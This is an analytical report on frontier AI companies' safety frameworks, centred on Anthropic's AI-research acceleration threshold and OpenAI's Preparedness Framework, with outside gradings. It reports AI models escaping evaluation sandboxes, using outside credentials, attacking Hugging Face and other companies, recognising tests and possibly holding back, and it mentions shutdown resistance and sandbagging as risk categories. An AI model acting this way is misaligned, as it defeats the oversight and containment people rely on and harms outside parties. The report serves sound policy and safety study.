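Anthropic's threshold for AI research combines the two approaches by giving exact numbers for something that no benchmark directly measures. Anthropic worries about AI that speeds up AI research because it could bring on every other danger faster than people can prepare.

A developer can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One, which we can call the replacement test, requires Anthropic's models to be able to fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did all their work for $5 billion would meet the test, but models that did nearly all of it for almost nothing would not.

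The doubling test can catch that kind of partial automation. It has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate.
- The baseline is progress without significant help from AI. The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect under those conditions and the fastest it has seen under them over at least three generations of models.
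- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress is easy to miscalculate because gains in AI multiply. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and better algorithms triple what each unit of that power achieves. The model improves as much as it would have with the old algorithms and 3 × 3 = 9 times the computing power, which Anthropic calls a 9-fold effective scale-up.

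Two years of ninefold growth multiply the total by 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the rate fits those two years of progress into one, so the yearly scale-up becomes 81-fold. Doubling the nine instead would give an 18-fold scale-up, which is only about 1.3 years of ordinary progress, since log 18 ÷ log 9 ≈ 1.32.

If the baseline is a *g*-fold scale-up per year, a year of progress at *s* times that rate gives a scale-up of *g* to the power *s*. OpenAI's Critical level requires progress at five times the 2024 rate. With Anthropic's illustrative baseline of a ninefold scale-up per year, a full year at five times the baseline rate would be a scale-up of 9⁵, or 59,049. The two companies' thresholds are so far apart that Anthropic could cross its own long before a company moving equally fast reached OpenAI's Critical level.

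AI can improve algorithms much more readily than it can produce more chips. If computing power still only triples in the year, algorithms must improve 27-fold to reach the 81-fold total, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic also warns against confusing its test with a doubling of researchers' productivity, which does not necessarily double progress. Researchers who write code twice as fast, for example, may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

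In July 2026 Anthropic specified that its threshold compares the pace of progress with the earlier pace, rather than with what the pace would have been without AI's help. Suppose ordinary sources of progress dry up, so that the yearly scale-up would be only 3-fold without AI, and AI tools bring it back to 9-fold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without them, because a 9-fold increase equals two successive 3-fold increases. Anthropic would not count this, since the overall pace is no faster than before and may not accelerate further, so a company could owe half its progress to AI and still be below the threshold.

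That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of runaway improvement, but it doesn't cover the separate danger that people gradually stop understanding how the company's models are made. Anthropic says the threshold has been hard to put into practical terms. Estimating what progress would look like without AI also gets harder each year, because there is no recent period without AI to observe.

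### Anthropic's determination in November 2026

Anthropic changed its assessment within weeks. In its August risk report, it put the acceleration of research at less than a factor of two. The September system card for Mythos 5.1 described the model's effect on research as in line with current trends. The next changes appeared in Anthropic's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public.

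In its original filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November the company added that this had already occurred. It also said that it "may imminently meet" the doubling test, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* that Anthropic had not found any current model to exceed the threshold and was still assessing the data.

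One week later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the system card, dated 9 November, the company judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that it did not seem close to passing the replacement test.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that compares the filings, quotes its new wording. Anthropic had determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall pace of progress, not on the performance of its existing models. It had also removed the sentence saying that it had not designated any current model. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat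 alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relies on reporting by Gizmodo, describes the same change.

The card and the amendment are compatible, because the card is about a single model and the amendment is about the company's pace, which also depends on models it has yet to build. Mowshowitz still rejects the card's conclusion. He cites METR's estimate, published days before, that research at Anthropic was going about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times, which is wide enough to be compatible with either answer. Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, reports an objection from the other side, that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' abilities. If computing power explains the speed-up, the doubling test is not met,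 however fast progress becomes.

#### Whether a forecast can cross a threshold

The policy's wording allows an expected acceleration to meet the threshold. The threshold opens with a description of what AI systems can do, but the doubling test applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" the faster rate. Including expectations makes sense because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the faster research has taken place, so a company that waits for them decides too late. Zinner makes this argument and supports it with the filing, where Anthropic describes much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators".

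The policy sets no time limit on "expect". Anthropic could mean that results will show a doubled pace from models the company already uses, or that some later model will cause the doubling. On the second reading, any developer that believes AI will eventually transform AI research has already met the threshold, whatever its present models can do. To exclude that reading, the policy would need a time limit, such as the next six months. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

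Outsiders also cannot check the forecast. Anthropic did not let METR publish the company's predictions for future models because, it said, such details could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has only the company's conclusion, whereas another laboratory could try to reproduce a test result.

#### The duties that follow

Beside the threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do:

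- finish ambitious security projects aimed at the world's best-resourced attackers;
- reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or models;
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, including by studying their internal workings;
- become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes together;
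- publish risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

The list begins with "We will", but a footnote describes it as a summary of commitments made elsewhere. Many of the goals belong to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, and the company calls Roadmap goals public targets rather than hard commitments. The policy does not require Anthropic to bring in new measures before its shares start trading, although Playtech.ro reports that Anthropic must do so.

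Anthropic's firmer duties apply only if it has a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the AI-research threshold. If a risk report covers such a model and omits important information, full external review is compulsory. Anthropic has not named any model that qualifies. A company that has crossed the threshold only on the basis of a forecast can therefore argue that this duty has not yet begun.

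The duty to delay development can apply on the basis of a forecast, because it covers a highly capable model that Anthropic has developed "or will imminently develop." It applies only if Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

Anthropic must discuss in each risk report whether it believes it has crossed its thresholds. The last report came out in August, so the next is due by February 2027. Anthropic may address the question sooner, since it wrote in the Mythos 5.2 card that it planned to publish more on acceleration soon, and in the filing that further reports would follow. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

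According to 杨, Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible. The company was considering a policy update to keep people in control. The current threshold is poorly suited to that purpose because it measures how fast research goes, not how much of it people still understand.

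### Determinations that a developer "cannot rule out" a threshold

Companies have often added safeguards without finding that a model crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied ASL-3, the stricter set of safeguards it had designed for models that could help novices make weapons. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model could do this, but had not determined that it could. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026, OpenAI used similar language about GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level in cybersecurity, and in September it declared that the model had reached that level.

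If a developer must apply safeguards whenever it can't rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, anyone who wants to release the model without them has to show that it lacks the capability. The burden of proof shifts if safeguards start only once the model has crossed the threshold. The people who want safeguards then have to show that the model is dangerous, and any doubt counts in favour of releasing it without them.

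Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder than showing that it has one. A single success proves that a model can do something, but a hundred failures may only mean that the testers used the wrong instructions or gave the model poor tools. A developer can be confident that a model lacks an ability mainly when it fails at much easier tasks, which leaves a large margin. Anthropic built this into its policy in October 2024 by requiring an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. As models improve, the margin disappears before anyone can show that they have the dangerous ability, and for a while developers can honestly say only that they cannot rule it out.

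A company that adds safeguards as a precaution also has less reason to run the expensive trials that would settle what its model can do, and it can use the safeguards as an excuse to skip them. If testers can never rule out that a model has reached a threshold, the threshold no longer distinguishes one model from another.

Anthropic does not always resolve doubt the same way. Under its current policy, it has met the AI-research threshold if it determines that one of the two tests is satisfied, so the burden of proof is on whoever thinks one has been. Anthropic was uncertain about Mythos 5.2 and therefore treated the threshold as not met, whereas similar uncertainty about Opus 4 had led it to add safeguards. How it resolves doubt matters less for CB-2, because models past CB-1 already have strong biological safeguards and the company's plan for CB-2 is largely to apply protections at least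 that strong to more uses.

Dangerous capabilities are also harder to rule out when models can recognise a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But it also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model outside its own release. The improvement may be real, or the model may have behaved better because it suspected a test. The same doubt applies to a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge, since a model that suspects a test might hold back. Anthropic says such suspicion makes real-world behaviour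 harder to predict, and it also draws on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testing and research into the model's internal workings. The transcripts are probably the best check on this problem, because a model doing ordinary work has less reason to think it is being tested.

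## Which harms, models and stages of development are covered

A framework's scope is the set of cases to which its rules apply, and a capability threshold makes no difference to dangers outside it. The developer decides which harms, models and stages of development (training, testing, internal deployment and release) the framework covers, and whose actions. Outsiders, staff or company leaders might misuse a model, or the model might do harm that nobody asked for.

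The four lines depend on one another. A company that worries only about outside attackers can leave most precautions until release, because until then outsiders can use the model only by stealing its weights, but one that worries about what the model itself might do has to start them during training.

### The harms each developer chose

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, looked for safety frameworks from eight developers. It found none from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The table gives its findings on the other five, except that the harms listed for Anthropic come from its July 2026 policy. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also revised their frameworks since then. Misaligned AI means AI that acts against its developer's intentions.

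| Developer | Harms covered | How the developer chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Commissioned research, experts, forecasters and talks with other companies (2025 version) |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Five tests, all of which a risk must pass |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned AI, on an exploratory basis | "Early research", with no formal method described |
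| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Works back from catastrophic outcomes to the ways AI could cause them |
| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control over AI | No formal method described |

Developers also differ on how bad an outcome must be. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is similar to the one in Anthropic's first policy. Anthropic now reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". On a plain reading, a chemical attack that killed 3,000 people would meet OpenAI's threshold but might not be severe enough to meet Anthropic's definition, although Anthropic's threshold for known weapons would probably cover a model that could help with such an attack.

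### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit rule for choosing harms. OpenAI sets thresholds and prepares safeguards for a risk only if it is:

- plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal route from an AI capability to severe harm;
- measurable: testers can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe: the harm could reach OpenAI's bar;
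- net new: without frontier AI, the same people could not cause the harm on that scale or at that cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

The novelty test excludes fewer harms than it seems to. Criminals have long broken into computers, but if AI let a lone criminal attack thousands of companies at once, that would count as new. The last test excludes more harms, such as a gradual loss of jobs. That loss could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would not be immediate and governments might be able to remedy it.

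Developers can exclude a risk from their frameworks because it is hard to measure. OpenAI, for example, stopped tracking nuclear and radiological risks in 2025, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. These risks are now a Research Category, OpenAI's term for a danger that it studies but has not yet set thresholds for. Other Research Categories include models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, and models that deliberately do badly on tests.

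### Persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the 2023 version of its framework and dropped it in 2025. It argued that many of the problems persuasion raises need society-wide solutions, such as standards and state laws for showing where AI content came from. It also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are and investigating influence operations.

OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its criteria but didn't say which one it failed to meet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the only technical ground he could find was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which Meta had proposed first. But OpenAI's explanation refers to its definition of severe harm, which suggests that severity was the problem. That definition covers deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. If a foreign government used AI to persuade a country's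 voters to elect its preferred candidate, there might be no deaths and the economic damage might be impossible to estimate, but most people would still call the harm severe.

After this change, OpenAI can still forbid political manipulation in its other documents, but no level of persuasive ability in a model obliges it to add safeguards before release.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's policy at the time left out persuasion because the company, after consulting experts, considered it "not yet sufficiently understood". The European Union's code of practice makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that signatories must always assess, even if their own frameworks leave it out.

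### Whether a narrow scope is better

OpenAI says a high bar for which risks it covers ensures that the worst ones get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic also wants to keep its policy focused on its central measures, and it deals with other obligations elsewhere. These aims are reasonable, since a company that tracks thirty harms may test for all of them badly. The harms also need to be measurable, because a developer can't keep a promise to act at a threshold if it can't tell whether a model has reached it.

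Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable risks. He argues that a company has to track risks long before they become problems, and that OpenAI may put off responding until it is too late.

A company can reasonably require a measurement before it sets a threshold for a risk. But if it covers only the risks it can measure, it has a reason not to develop tests for the others. OpenAI's Research Categories reduce this problem, but OpenAI sets no date by which it must start tracking a risk or explain why it hasn't. A company could instead choose which risks to cover by their severity, and use measurability only to decide between a threshold and a broader precaution.

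### Which models, and whose actions

OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing safeguards report covers the risk. This includes every frontier model it plans to release, and agents that substantially advance what AI can do, even if only its own staff will use them. It also includes an existing model if its circumstances change, such as when OpenAI publishes its weights or lets customers retrain it. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

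Whether OpenAI's framework applies to a model doesn't depend on how much computing power was used to train it. Legal thresholds for computing power matter only for OpenAI's separate compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Computing power is easier to check than a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, but a rule based on it can miss a small model with dangerous abilities.

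OpenAI plans separately for malicious users and misaligned models because they call for different safeguards. Vetting customers can keep a model away from terrorists, but it doesn't stop a model from causing harm by itself. To address that risk, OpenAI might show that the model can't carry out harmful tasks alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that it has no access to anything it could damage.

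In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman welcomes the new version's attention to misaligned models in internal use, which he considers much better than the single sentence on alignment in the 2023 version. But he finds the suggested safeguards inadequate and points out that only the cybersecurity category triggers them. At the High level for AI research, OpenAI requires only security controls, even though a model that does much of the company's research may have the best opportunity to tamper with its successors.

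Developers promise less about threats from their own people. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, every frontier developer should be able to stop malicious insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round its internal rules. It doesn't commit to meeting that standard unilaterally. OpenAI says its approach to Critical models must withstand malicious insiders as well as outsiders. But senior executives at both companies make the final decisions about whether safeguards are adequate, so the frameworks offer limited protection against them.

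### Training, testing and internal use

Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs security controls during development and safeguards against severe harm before deployment. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. For High cyber capability, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment.

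Apart from the security controls, the main text of OpenAI's framework has no rules for containing a model during testing, even though testers work with the model at its most dangerous. OpenAI wants its evaluations to show everything an attacker could get out of a model, so testers use the strongest settings, the best supporting software and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds.

#### The Hugging Face incident

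In July 2026 OpenAI's agents reached outside systems during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the model involved as unreleased. California has since sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges that this was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

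OpenAI had warned of this kind of danger in its 2025 framework, which was still in force. It said a model able to act alone for long periods and bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. But what the framework required in July depends on how one classifies the evaluation.

If the evaluation counted as large-scale internal deployment, a model at the High cyber level needed safeguards against misalignment. The main text is unclear about whether it did, though deploying a model ordinarily means using it for work rather than testing it. If the evaluation was only part of development, a High model needed security controls, and the stronger requirement for safeguards during development applied only at the Critical level. OpenAI did not announce until 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might be at the Critical level. The framework also allowed OpenAI to apply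 its rules to a model partway through development if OpenAI itself judged that forecasts suggested a severe risk.

If its security controls were good enough, OpenAI could therefore argue that it had followed its framework. It could also argue that a document about catastrophes need not cover every laboratory accident, and the reported damage was far below its threshold for severe harm. But a high threshold is a poor reason to leave testing out, because a model that gets out of a test environment is an early warning of the loss of control that the framework is supposed to prevent.

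After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its work and extended its monitoring. In a statement on 18 August, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI said that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring now covers all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) in which a model at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol uses tools. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If a critical security boundary seems to be at stake, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

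This coverage depends on what a model can do and whether it has tools, so it applies long before release. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

#### OpenAI's division of the stages since November

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal doesn't cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI's post of 18 November addressed training, internal deployment and external deployment, with a different main safeguard for each.

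During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment. Training environments have no live internet connection and several layers of isolation, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxes alone can't contain highly capable models. On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access despite its isolation. OpenAI has since described a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so that projects don't each need their own off switch.

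During internal deployment, staff may connect a model to the internet and to company messages, code and infrastructure. Strict containment would make the model much less useful, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring. After release, OpenAI also has to deal with misuse and misalignment at scale.

Internal use can also reveal problems that tests missed. For example, an OpenAI model designed to work alone for very long periods showed unwanted behaviour during limited, monitored use by staff. Problems can also appear earlier, during training. OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* that it tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses them when deciding whether to continue or modify training.

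The November post divides development into stages more clearly than the 2025 framework does, and tests of unreleased models presumably belong to the research stage. But the post mostly describes current practice. OpenAI's commitments are in the framework, which the company said in August it would rewrite.

#### Anthropic's rule for internal models

Anthropic covers internal models mainly by promising to report on them. Its risk reports must cover a model that only staff use if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between risk reports that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis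 within 30 days. The next risk report must also review the decision to deploy the model internally.

The 30 days run from Anthropic's determination, not from the model's first use. If staff started using a model on 1 March and Anthropic made its determination on 1 May, the analysis would be due on 31 May, three months after first use. Chemical and biological risks don't trigger the rule for internal models, though they can trigger a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a model. An employee could therefore have access to an unreleased model with much greater knowledge of chemical or biological weapons without the 30-day rule applying.

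OpenAI can require safeguards for large-scale internal use, whereas Anthropic's rule requires only disclosure after such use has begun. OpenAI's approach offers more protection if the company follows it, but Anthropic's is easier for outsiders to check because they can see whether it has published an analysis.

Neither company's rule clearly covers a model that is still being tested. Anthropic has also had breaches. Infosecurity Magazine reported in a headline that Claude escaped testing and breached three companies. Such a breach would start Anthropic's 30-day period only if the company regarded the model as internally deployed and determined that the model's risks significantly exceeded those it had already analysed.

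## What the developer is bound to do when a trigger is met

When a model reaches a capability threshold, the "then" half of the if-then commitment takes effect. Developers' wording of this half ranges from duties that an outsider could check to statements of little more than hope.

### Four questions to ask of a commitment

How far a commitment binds a company depends on what the company promises to do, under what condition, who judges whether the condition is met, and what happens if the company breaks its promise.

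In its policy, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff, job candidates or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. The promise is clear and unconditional, and anyone who receives a contract from Anthropic can check whether it contains such terms.

OpenAI makes a much bigger promise, to "halt further development" if a model reaches its Critical level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, notes that OpenAI doesn't say whether it would also withdraw models already in use. OpenAI's management decides whether a model has reached the level, so an outsider who thinks one has can show that OpenAI judged badly but not that it broke its promise.

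Developers are vaguest about the consequences of a breach. OpenAI's board may reverse a management decision. Anthropic has a fuller procedure. Staff can report a suspected breach, anonymously if they like, to the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. The company must investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and update its board every quarter. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

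The frameworks set no penalty for breaking these commitments, so under them the main sanction is embarrassment. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although SaferAI says it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

### From firm duty to mere intention

The table shows grades for promises made by five companies. Anthropic's promises come from its July 2026 policy. The others come from the versions of the companies' frameworks that SaferAI studied, and Google DeepMind and xAI have since revised theirs.

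| Strength | What the company wrote | What would break the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Firm duty | Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months | Six months without a report |
| Firm duty | G42 will have outsiders audit its compliance every year | A year without an audit |
| Duty that depends on the company's own finding | OpenAI will halt development at the Critical level | Carrying on after OpenAI itself finds that a model has reached the level |
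| Public goal | Anthropic will "openly grade" its progress on its Frontier Safety Roadmap | Hiding a missed goal, but not missing it |
| Recommendation | Google DeepMind, on models that speed up AI research: "Substantially strengthened security is therefore recommended" | Nothing |
| Intention | Google DeepMind is "actively researching approaches" to its highest level of misalignment risk | Giving up the research |
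| Permission | xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Nothing |

The last row is barely a commitment, since xAI could switch off its own system anyway. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some cases, but by August it had written only that it "may notify" them.

A commitment that uses the word "will" may still require little of the developer. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a risk report, for example, it promises either to keep its practice in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy changes. It could describe a safeguard in February, drop it in April, disclose the change in August and still have kept that promise. Anthropic adds that it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk, which is weaker wording than "will".

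### Anthropic's plans and its advice to the industry

Anthropic's current policy separates duties from recommendations unusually clearly. For each capability threshold, a table lists Anthropic's own plan beside what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't, because it could fall behind less careful rivals without making the world safer.

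For CB-1, the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's plan nearly matches its recommendation. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 safeguards. It expects them to support the "strong argument" it recommends, that neither its products nor stolen weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But it doesn't guarantee this, because attackers keep adapting.

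The gap is wider for CB-2, which concerns novel weapons and well-funded attackers. Anthropic recommends safeguards that even these attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably. For protecting the weights, this would probably mean roughly level 4 on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans only to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most worrying routes to such weapons. These steps would not necessarily prevent a well-funded group from stealing the weights.

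For misaligned AI, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic itself plans to use its risk reports to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk. So it has committed to reporting this risk, but not to keeping it below any particular level.

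Anthropic's reason for separating the two is most convincing for measures that would delay it a lot, such as the pauses it originally promised, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. It is less convincing for misaligned AI, where Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its own recommendation. If it does, keeping a firm promise would require little extra work. Its refusal to make one suggests that it sees a real chance of falling short, and it does warn that models may increasingly detect and manipulate tests.

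### Safeguards against misuse, theft and misalignment

The safeguards in these documents do three different jobs, and developers have promised far more on some than on others.

Developers usually guard against misuse by putting several obstacles in an attacker's way. As part of ASL-3, Anthropic filters dangerous content, pays outsiders to find jailbreaks (ways of getting round the safeguards), and gathers intelligence on attackers. OpenAI sets three aims for its safeguards: the model should resist jailbreaks, monitoring should catch harmful use, and only vetted users should get the riskiest abilities.

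SaferAI found that no company says how well such safeguards must work, for instance by requiring that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed. xAI's August 2025 framework is a rare exception to this finding, since it set a limit of one answer in 20 restricted requests. Most companies promise only that a safeguard will exist.

Companies are more specific about preventing the theft of model weights. METR found measures to protect them in 11 of the 12 frameworks it compared. Amazon spends nearly three pages on security and names the encryption standards it uses, which is why SaferAI gave it 74% for security measures, the highest score. Anthropic and OpenAI got 40%, Meta 10%, and Naver and xAI 0%. SaferAI suggests that security is better specified than other safeguards because companies can borrow established methods from cybersecurity.

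A list of controls doesn't show which attackers they can stop. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand. It argued that the relevant danger was many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. The argument is plausible for that threat, but the exclusion means that ASL-3 security need not stop a determined employee with the right access.

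Promises about misaligned models are the weakest. SaferAI gave the companies a median score of 6% for measures against loss of control, and the highest score was OpenAI's 30%. OpenAI's conditions for treating a misaligned model as safe enough describe what the company hopes to show, but not how it would show it or what result would count as failure. Since nobody yet knows how to prove that a very capable model is trustworthy, a detailed promise might be worthless. But even without a scientific advance, a company could promise what it will do if it can't show that a model is safe enough.

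### What "acceptable" risk leaves open

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a company has applied its safeguards. Most frameworks ultimately rely on a judgement that this risk is acceptable, which involves several unstated decisions.

OpenAI specifies how much death or damage counts as severe harm, but not what chance of such harm it would accept. Suppose a model could contribute to an attack that kills 5,000 people. If the chance of that attack is one in 100 each year, the expected toll is 50 deaths a year. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected toll is one death every 20 years. OpenAI could call either risk acceptable without contradicting its definition of severe harm.

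SaferAI gives an example of a complete statement: less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. None of the twelve companies had written anything like it. Meta wrote about reducing risk to "moderate levels" without defining the phrase, and xAI reserved shutdowns for risks that are "material and unjustifiable".

Developers must also decide what they may weigh against the risk. Anthropic must explain in each risk report whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company adds little to the risk from other developers' models. That promise is commendable, but Anthropic can still comply with its policy by publishing a report that describes a serious danger and argues for going ahead.

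Senior executives decide whether to accept the risk of a release at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for accepting it relies heavily on comparisons with other developers' models. The company gets much of the benefit of a release, while the people who might die in a pandemic have no say in the decision.

Developers could reply that nobody can estimate these probabilities, so publishing a figure such as 1% would give a false impression of knowledge. This is largely true, but a company that decides to release a model has already judged, however roughly, that the probability is low enough. It could publish a range and its reasons, which would at least let outsiders see whether the level of risk it accepts rises over time.

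### How outsiders grade the texts

SaferAI's study is the most detailed grading of these frameworks. It scores twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores run from 0%, when a company doesn't mention a practice, to 100%, when its text is exemplary. Identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process each count for a quarter of the total.

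Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best passage on each criterion from the twelve would have scored 54%, so every company could have made stronger commitments by copying what others had already written.

Governance has the widest gap between typical and best text, with a median score of 20% against 75% for the best passages combined. For risk analysis, even the best passages combined would score only 39%, the lowest of any category. SaferAI suggests an explanation that seems largely right: boards, risk officers and auditors are old institutions that AI companies could simply adopt, whereas methods for measuring AI risks may not exist yet.

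An 18% score reflects what a company's framework promises, not how safe the company is. A company can score well for a threshold that it has set too high, and it can also ignore what it wrote. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a system card despite having committed to share its evaluation results. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. It discloses this and publishes its reasons for every score, but G42's ranking calls for some caution.

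The study argues that vague commitments make a company's conduct hard to predict, partly because they use words like "may". Companies also often promise to develop safeguards later instead of naming them, as when Google DeepMind wrote of "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations". They then leave the final decision to executives. The study concludes that the documents work better as tools for a company's own learning than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account.

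The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses expert judgement instead of fixed weights. For its summer edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies and 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks. Seven experts graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Developer | SaferAI: whole framework | Future of Life Institute: safety frameworks |
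|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two rankings are similar, but they aren't independent, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. The index grades also reflect more than the text of the frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework and still got a D−, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral, which also have no published framework, got an F.

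Anthropic received its B− after rewriting the policy that SaferAI had graded. The reviewers considered the new text the most detailed of all, with good definitions, thresholds and outside reviews. But the policy's most important promise, to pause, had become weaker, and the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse that change.

#### What OpenAI's text requires and what it allows

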